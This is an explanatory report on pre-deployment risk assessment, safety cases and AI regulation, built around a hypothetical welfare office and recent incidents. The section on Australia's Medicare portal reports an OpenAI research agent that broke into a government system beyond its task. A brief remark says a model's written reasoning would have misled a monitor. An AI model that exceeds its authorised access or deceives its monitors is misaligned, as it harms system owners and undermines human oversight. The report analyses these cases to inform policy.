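The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the Dutch study, civil society staff added ways to complain and asked technical questions, while city staff added the politicians who approve the system. One member of the ombudsman's staff said that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. If the managers of the welfare office did an STPA alone, they might not think to include the tribunal.

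Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete. De Troya and colleagues list nine, but most of the extra ones are subdivisions. For example, they list an action of the wrong size separately, such as stopping a whole benefit over a £10 overpayment, while Leveson and Thomas treat it as a form of wrongly giving an action. A tired analyst can still miss cases within each type, even if the list of types is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. *From Silos to Systems* warns that a poor analysis can give outsiders a false sense of assurance.

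STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way metal parts do, so a calculated probability can be badly wrong. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

If the welfare office finds 40 scenarios and can fix only ten, it should consider how often each one is likely to happen, although a bad estimate can be worse than none. The constraints can also conflict. If the office pays everyone until an officer has decided, fewer eligible people lose their income, but some ineligible people receive money for longer. The office can use an STPA to see that both losses are possible, but it needs estimates from trials like the ones described earlier to decide between them.

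### A safety case for the welfare office

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim states what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence might be test results or staff records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, so that a reader who disagrees can say exactly where it goes wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts these arguments into types, including comparisons with other systems and arguments based on a formal risk assessment.

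The office's case uses a risk assessment. Its top claim is that the office will refuse fewer than 200 eligible claimants a year if officers spend 30 minutes on each review. Four other claims support it. All the figures are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model flags no more than 1,600 eligible claimants a year | In six months of shadow mode, investigators checked every flag and found 800 mistaken ones |
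| Officers clear at least 90% of mistaken flags | During the pilot, they cleared 90 of the 100 that an assessor had planted |
| Officers spend 30 minutes on each flag | The pilot's time records |
| The office refuses nobody without a flag | Its procedures and payment records |

The argument is that an eligible person can lose her benefit only if the model flags her by mistake and an officer then fails to clear the flag. The expected number of wrongful refusals is therefore

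1,600 × (1 − 0.90) = 160

which is below 200.

The office should now ask someone to look for flaws in this argument. A critic could start with the 90% clearance rate. Officers must clear more than 87.5% of mistaken flags to keep wrongful refusals below 200, but a result of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%, which would mean 272 wrongful refusals. If officers kept clearing 90%, the assessor would need to plant about 700 claims before the low end of the range of compatible rates passed 87.5%. At half an hour per claim, officers would need about 350 hours to review them.

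The planted claims may also be too easy, because the assessor probably invented employers who answer the phone. Suppose that in a fifth of the real cases the employer can't be reached, and officers clear only half of those. The officers would then wrongly refuse 160 people in that group and 128 of the others, or 288 in total. The assessor should also plant some claims with unreachable employers.

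Officers also may not always have 30 minutes for each review. If a backlog cuts reviews to five minutes for two months of the year, and officers clear only half the mistaken flags during those months, the total rises to about 267. Records from a pilot with a light caseload can't rule this out.

The critic should also ask how the office counts wrongful refusals. If it counts only those that the tribunal overturns, and only half of the people affected appeal, 300 wrongful refusals will look like 150.

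The top claim could be true even if all 199 people were irregular earners and each waited nine months for her money. To show that the deployment is acceptably safe, and not only that it meets a target, the office also needs claims about the risk to each group and the length of each loss.

### Indicators and stop conditions

More testing can resolve some of these doubts in advance, but not the one about backlogs, because that depends on what managers do next year. The office can only state its assumption about backlogs and keep checking it.

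Leveson and Thomas recommend doing this for every assumption on which safety depends. Their example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which tells pilots to change altitude when another aircraft is too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow it even if a controller on the ground gave a conflicting instruction. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One of the airlines had long failed to train its pilots to follow the system in such a conflict. The Swiss control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for a while it had used only one at night. Anyone checking could have taken either fact as a warning.

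The welfare office can attach an indicator to each assumption, along with a result that would make it stop.

| Assumption | Indicator | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most 1,600 mistaken flags a year, or 32% of its flags | Full investigation of a random sample of flags | 40% or more are mistaken |
| Officers clear 90% of mistaken flags | 200 planted mistaken flags every quarter | Officers clear fewer than 170 |
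| Officers spend 30 minutes on each review | Weekly time records | More than one review in ten takes less than 20 minutes |
| The model's owner learns of every reversal | Comparison of the tribunal's list with the owner's | A reversal is still missing after a month |

If a stop condition is met, the office stops acting on new flags and pays the newly flagged claims as normal until it has found and fixed the cause. It should agree to this before launch, because people may try to explain away a bad result once they have one.

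Choosing the thresholds means trading off false alarms against missed problems. If officers still clear 90% of mistaken flags, they will fall below 170 by chance in about 1% of quarters. If their true rate drops to 80%, the check will catch it about 95% of the time. But a drop to 85% would already mean 240 wrongful refusals a year, and the check would miss it in slightly more than half of quarters.

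Several small changes can together make the top claim false without triggering any stop condition. Suppose 38% of flags are now mistaken and officers clear 86% of them. Both figures are within their limits, but officers miss the other 14% of the 1,900 mistaken flags, which results in 266 wrongful refusals. The office therefore also needs to check the top claim directly by reinvestigating a random sample of its refusals, including ones that were never appealed.

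### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can become paperwork to confirm a decision people have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression.

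The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The judge who led the inquiry described its history in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Ministry of Defence left the work entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still unresolved.

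The Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that the people involved mostly assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. So Haddon-Cave blames the way people used safety cases more than the method itself, and still calls safety cases invaluable.

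Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, set out to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have examined what could make it unsafe. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, years before the Nimrod fire. One witness told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

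The welfare office could easily repeat this. If a manager saw the estimate of 160 before choosing 200 as the limit, the case would pass by design, and an outsider reading the finished document couldn't tell. The office should record the limit and the reason for it before running the tests.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that their job is to manage risk and not to assume safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to play a major part in writing them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and stating where work remains. Kelly also warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge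 it. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long, and complicated diagrams can make this problem worse because they impress readers without improving the argument.

Changing the name probably won't achieve much by itself. Bringing the work in-house is more useful, but the welfare office's manager, who knows her office well, also wants the model approved. She and her officers could write the case, and the ministry could pay someone else to challenge it and publish the objections that remain. The stop conditions also help, because a case that includes a number can be publicly shown to be wrong.

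### A laboratory's case and a deployer's case

Safety cases are spreading from industries such as aviation to AI. England's health service already requires them for clinical software, and researchers have proposed them for the most advanced AI models. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists 16 arguments that a developer could use and rates each on how practical it is, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three. Arguments based on monitoring and on reading the model's written reasoning are among the highest rated. However, the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 would have misled a monitor, which is a reason for caution about arguments that rely on it.

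A developer has to argue that its model is safe without knowing who will use it or for what. It can argue that the model can't do serious harm, whoever uses it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a template for such a case, a "cyber inability argument", in which the developer tries to show that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. If the argument succeeds, it covers every customer. But it no longer works once a model has those skills, as OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder because people will keep trying to get round them.

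The welfare office can make a much narrower case, since it knows its claimants, its officers and the 30 minutes they get. It has to show only that this use is acceptably safe, not that nobody could misuse the model. But it can't see how the company trained the model, and it may hear about a change only afterwards.

In 2025 Habli, McDermid and other researchers at York proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a framework for safety cases for both narrow systems and frontier models. A balanced case covers physical safety, matters such as privacy and fairness, and the trade-offs between them. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical parts in a single argument that a reader can trace. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by considering context and focusing most on the largest risks. At the welfare office, a balanced case would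 have to mention the irregular earners, whom the top claim leaves out. The framework can't determine how many wrongful refusals among them would be too many.

A deployer can use a laboratory's safety case as evidence in its own. Suppose the office switches from its scoring model to an agent and needs to show, as part of its case, that the agent won't get into the payment system. The laboratory's tests might support this, but only if they covered the same version, with the same safeguards on and similar tools and permissions. The office would also have to test its own access controls, because the laboratory has never seen them. And it should add a stop condition for updates, so that if the model changes, the agent stops handling real claims until someone has checked which evidence still applies.

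## What laws require before and after deployment

The managers of the hypothetical welfare office voluntarily wrote a safety case and agreed on stop conditions. Managers who are short of money might not do so unless the law required it. Several governments now require an assessment before anyone uses certain AI systems, but a system that needs one in Canada may not need one in Europe or the United States.

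The table compares five sets of rules by what triggers an assessment, whether the provider or the deployer carries it out, what they must examine, who checks their work, what the public gets to see, and what happens when a system fails. The EU's AI Act applies to companies and public bodies. A White House memorandum covers US federal agencies, and a Treasury Board directive covers Canadian federal agencies. England's health service has two linked standards for clinical software. SB 53, a California law from 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models.

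| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive | England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in a listed field, or in a product such as a medical device | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Software makes or helps make an administrative decision | Health software could affect patients' care | A very large training run |
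| Who assesses | Provider; public bodies and some companies add a rights assessment | Agency that uses the AI | Department that uses the software | Manufacturer and health organisation, separately | Developer |
| What they examine | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Benefits, data, costs and effects on rights | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment | Harm to patients | Catastrophic risks |
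| Who checks | Usually the provider itself | A reviewer inside the agency | An independent expert, for all but the lowest level | Each organisation's own clinical safety officer | No compulsory outside check |
| What the public sees | An entry in an EU database | A list of uses, and summaries of waivers | The completed questionnaire | Nothing compulsory | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
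| On failure | Correct, withdraw or stop using the system; possible fines | Stop using the AI | Treasury Board may take measures against the department | Reduce unacceptable risks before going live | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

### Which systems need an assessment

The EU Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. The welfare model very probably falls under this use. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. The vendor might claim the exemption on the grounds that the model only prepares work for an officer, but the model scores each claimant using her personal records.

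The American rule depends on how much the AI contributes to a decision. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it to detect benefit fraud or decide whether someone stays eligible for benefits.

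An American official can rebut that presumption in writing. At a federal version of the welfare office, the official might argue that the principal basis for a suspension is the officer's review, not the flag. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which answers part of this argument. But the memorandum also allows for AI to be part of a decision without being its principal basis. The official's argument looks weak if officers have five minutes a file and suspend half of the people the model wrongly flags. Somebody has to measure how often officers suspend wrongly flagged people before the official relies on their review.

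Robodebt would probably have escaped both rules, because it used arithmetic that people had written down in advance. The memorandum excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the EU Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of an official, including a simple set of rules, so a Canadian Robodebt would have needed an assessment. The Canadian approach makes more sense for welfare, since a person who gets a false debt is no better off because a simple program calculated it. (Data protection law may still require a separate assessment in Europe.)

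### The European Union's duties for providers and deployers

The EU AI Act places most obligations on the provider. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though the Act sets no numerical threshold.

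Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers technical information. The welfare model's vendor would have to deal with late wage reports, at least by warning the office about them, but it wouldn't have to do anything about a manager who expects 84 files a day.

Under Article 26, the office has its own duties as the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who needs a manager's signature to clear a flag arguably lacks the authority, and one who has only five minutes for each file lacks the support.

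Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk. It also sets out how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how someone can complain.

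This is much closer than a model test to the analysis the welfare office needs. How much it helps the cleaner depends on how the office describes the people affected. If the office lists only "claimants", it can report an average risk of 0.8% and miss the 6% risk for irregular earners, which it might notice if it named them as a group. The office has to notify a national regulator of the results and publish a summary, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval to go ahead.

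Providers of most listed systems, including welfare systems, also check their own compliance. An outside body must check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. So a vendor could legally sell the welfare model without showing its evidence to anyone outside the company. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and the vendor knows its model best. But the vendor also wants to sell the model, and the Nimrod's safety case shows the danger of assessors starting from the belief that a product is safe.

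After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents to the regulator. It usually has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

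An eviction isn't on that list. The vendor would have to report the cleaner losing her home only if, for example, the eviction seriously harmed her health or the refusal was discriminatory. The vendor might never report the 500 extra wrongful refusals among irregular earners to the regulator as incidents, even though the office would count each one as a loss.

#### The 2026 changes

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the welfare model, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and notes that the EU did not withdraw any rules that already applied.

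The Omnibus also added two prohibitions, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that some categories of business now face easier requirements.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two other changes. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, gets a larger role in enforcement, and organisations get a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The broader legal basis could help the welfare office, which can't tell whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others unless it knows the ethnicity of at least some claimants. Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check only because it could compare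 applicants by nationality.

For now, a European welfare office can start using a scoring model without a fundamental rights impact assessment. Even without the delay, the cleaner might wait years for the Act's protection, because the original version gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

### American agencies

Vought's memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Brookings, a research institute, reports that the new version merged the two categories but kept similar requirements. Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must complete an impact assessment and test the AI in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. The agency must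 also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and let staff and the public give feedback.

The impact assessment has to compare the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. It also covers data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and any comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk. If a benefits agency used the welfare model, a named official would have to sign to accept the risk for irregular earners, provided the assessment mentioned them. The reviewer might hesitate to object because he works for the same agency.

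An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad. Paying benefits is a critical operation, so an agency with a backlog could argue that it has no time for further testing. To limit this, the memorandum requires the officer to renew each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

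Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This duty is stricter than anything in the Canadian or English rules, but the cleaner couldn't enforce it. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends on the agency and the White House. The memorandum also doesn't apply to national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

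### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. The questions cover the project, the data, the type of decision and the possible effects on people. The answers produce a raw impact score, which is a percentage of the maximum, and a separate score for safeguards such as consultation and data checks.

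If the safeguards score at least 80% of their maximum, the department multiplies the raw score by 0.85. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result puts the system in one of four levels:

| Final score | Level | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none; brief and easy to reverse |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate; probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High; hard to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high; irreversible |

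Higher levels bring more duties, including fuller explanations and more outside review. From level III up, a person has to make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

Suppose the welfare model has a raw score of 58%. If its safeguards score 78%, the final score is still 58%, the model is at level III, and an officer must make each decision. If the office consults a few more people and raises the safeguards score to 82%, the final score is

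58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

which puts the model at level II, where the software may decide alone. The office could thus earn permission to remove the officer by improving its score for other safeguards. That might be reasonable if those safeguards prevented as many wrongful refusals as the officer did, but the formula doesn't check.

A score has the advantage that officials can't simply declare a system low-risk. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, but it must publish the results, so a welfare charity could look up the answers and dispute them. An American charity could see only that an assessment existed, unless the agency chose to publish more.

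### Two safety cases in England's health service

In England, the DCB0129 standard requires a manufacturer of health software to keep a hazard log and write a safety case for its product. DCB0160 requires the hospital or clinic that uses the product to do the same for its own setting. The manufacturer and the deployer must each appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced, registered clinician who approves the work.

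The manufacturer of a sepsis alert could show that the software calculates the score correctly and warn that most alerts will be false. The hospital would then have to consider who receives the alerts at night and how staff will cope with the false ones. It would have to repeat the analysis if it changed staffing in a way that affected the alert.

Dividing the work can leave gaps. The manufacturer may assume that the hospital will train its staff, while the hospital assumes that staff need no special training to use software that has a safety case. DCB0160 addresses this by requiring the hospital to use the manufacturer's safety case when preparing its own, but that helps only if somebody reads it critically. Neither organisation has to publish its safety case.

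The standards apply to any health software, whether or not it uses AI. Their current versions date from 2018, before hospitals began using language models, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

British welfare offices have no equivalent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls on the government to legislate on AI safety. One of the ten gaps the MPs identify is the lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

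### When testing becomes deployment

The laws differ on when these duties start to apply. Under the EU Act, a provider places a system on the market when it first makes the system available on the EU market. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, for the intended purpose. The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a system is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

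Under Article 60, a provider may test an unreleased high-risk system on real people. The regulator must approve the test plan, the test can normally last at most six months, and the provider must be able to reverse or ignore the system's outputs. Participants must usually give informed consent. Under this rule, an applicant in Amsterdam could have refused to take part in the Smart Check pilot.

Claimants who consent to the welfare office's test may differ from those who refuse. If people with irregular earnings distrust the office and stay out, the test will miss the group the office most needs to study. Requiring consent still seems right when a wrong output could stop someone's income, but the office should compare those who agreed with its other claimants before it relies on the results. If the vendor's model is already on the market, the office's pilot is ordinary use and all the high-risk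 duties apply.

American agencies get more freedom. The memorandum exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in and out "when possible" and apply the other practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define limited scale, so an American official might well have counted HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, which suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, as limited.

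Canada's directive excludes systems in a test environment. This exclusion is reasonable for a model that runs on old claims in a closed office, but agents can escape from a test environment and harm people before they count as deployed under any of these laws.

### Rules for frontier developers

Laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, apply based on the model rather than how it is used. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion of damage, in a single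 incident.

A welfare office could buy an agent built on such a model. The developer's framework might reassure the office that the agent won't help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer has no duty to consider people with irregular incomes. The office's scoring model is far too small for SB 53 to apply, although it could wrongly refuse hundreds of people.

California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside the lab than the rules for deployers do. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. But large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there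 is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

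| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
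| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI and cybersecurity bodies heard of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had made it public | 97 |

The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

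No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report some breaches of personal information, but the agent doesn't appear to have accessed any. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

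Laws elsewhere might not have helped much either. California's reporting duty almost certainly would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, even the much larger attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold.

If the portal had belonged to a European health ministry, it would be less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The EU Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but reading file names and health statistics probably isn't serious harm. The Act's accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, but OpenAI could have disputed whether this breach was serious. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging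 Face incident, but GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report.

The rules for deployers would have helped Services Australia even less. It hadn't bought or used the agent, so no impact assessment of its own AI could have revealed the risk. OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, and the people at risk were outsiders who had no reason to know the agent existed.

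#### What a reporting duty could have changed

A deadline of 15 days from when the company learned of the breach would have moved the report from 10 September to 27 August at the latest, removing 14 of the 83 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, which passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. Such a deadline may even discourage a company from looking for breaches, because it starts to run only when the company finds one. OpenAI found this breach because it chose to search its records after the attack on Hugging Face, so a reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet.

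A law that sets a reporting deadline for companies should also name somebody to read the report and pass it on. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems hadn't detected the breach. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and senior officials heard about it only after nine days.

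Deciding which incidents to report is harder. If a law covers only deaths, injuries and other serious harm, the government won't hear about agents that break into systems and happen to do little damage, although the next break-in might reach patients' records. But a very broad law could produce more reports than the regulator can review. OpenAI searched billions of evaluation and training runs. If one run in a million contained a small unauthorised step, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. A sensible rule would require a prompt report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage, and a periodic summary of lesser cases.

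Australia may adopt something similar. In November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised mandatory reporting, a regulator and a bill in 2027. The reporting recommendation is more cautious, telling the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no new duty and has no start date. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta observe of AI breakouts generally in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

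## Whether required assessments change what is deployed

A deployer who has to assess a system before using it can skip the assessment, do it badly, or do it well and ignore the result. To judge whether the requirement protects anyone, we need to know whether the deployer did the assessment, whether it was sound, and whether it changed or stopped the deployment.

Suppose a law requires 100 welfare offices to assess the same scoring model. Sixty complete the assessment, 30 of those separately check the results for claimants with irregular earnings, and ten of those 30 then keep such claimants on the old procedure. A ministry that counts completed forms will report 60% compliance, although the law has changed what happens to claimants at only ten offices. Most of the real evidence is about completed forms, because outsiders can check those most easily.

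### American agencies after the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the White House memorandum's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very different responses.

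| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Says it paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Says it removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
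| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |

The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are some of the best evidence that the deadline changed what agencies use. But FedScoop doesn't report why the department withdrew them. An assessment may have found a fault, or staff may have run out of time to fill in the forms, in which case the deadline could have stopped useful systems as easily as harmful ones. The 90 completed entries, which cover software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, show that somebody recorded an assessment but not that the testing was good.

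Reclassifying a system exempts it from the requirements, even if the system itself stays the same. Reclassification is sometimes correct. For example, the Department of Energy reclassified two uses at one of its laboratories, including Microsoft's general office assistant, which may well not be the principal basis for any decision about a person's rights or safety.

The figures from the Department of Health and Human Services are harder to explain. Of the nearly 450 AI uses in its inventory, the department classed only two as high-impact and had not yet deployed either, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The share classed as high-impact was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so more of its AI probably affects patients directly, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

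How an agency describes an AI tool can affect whether the tool gets extra safeguards. The health department's refugee office receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released from its care. In 2024 it listed an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should handle first, and placed it in the category with extra safeguards. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry that mentions only extracting information and checking whether forms are complete, which the department decided was not high-impact. If the office did remove the ranking, the rule may have made the tool safer. If it only reworded the entry, a report about a child in danger could still wait because the software ranked it low.

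#### What the inspectors found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside but report independently, have checked some of these entries. In September 2026 the inspector general responsible for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported on five deployed high-impact systems that help the tax agency choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the memorandum.

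Inspectors also had reason to doubt the assessments. Staff said they had checked data quality, but four of the five systems had no records of testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. All five drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original records for operational decisions.

More than five months after the deadline, the IRS was still using the systems without the required assessments, which it promised to finish by November 2026.

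USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that 73 of 82 AI uses at the Department of Agriculture had gone into operation without an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's decision that a system's security risks are acceptable. That figure doesn't measure how many impact assessments were missing. To check those, the inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact, and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The report attributes this to a process that put adopting AI ahead of controlling it. The inspectors made four recommendations, none of which was to switch anything off. The department agreed to all four, with deadlines between June and December 2026.

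### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain software they use to choose among candidates. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

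In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report, but that isn't a compliance rate, because the law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or outweighs other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The other 373 may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, or may be breaking it. Some may also have stopped using the software, as the title of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests, but counting published audits can't reveal that effect on deployment.

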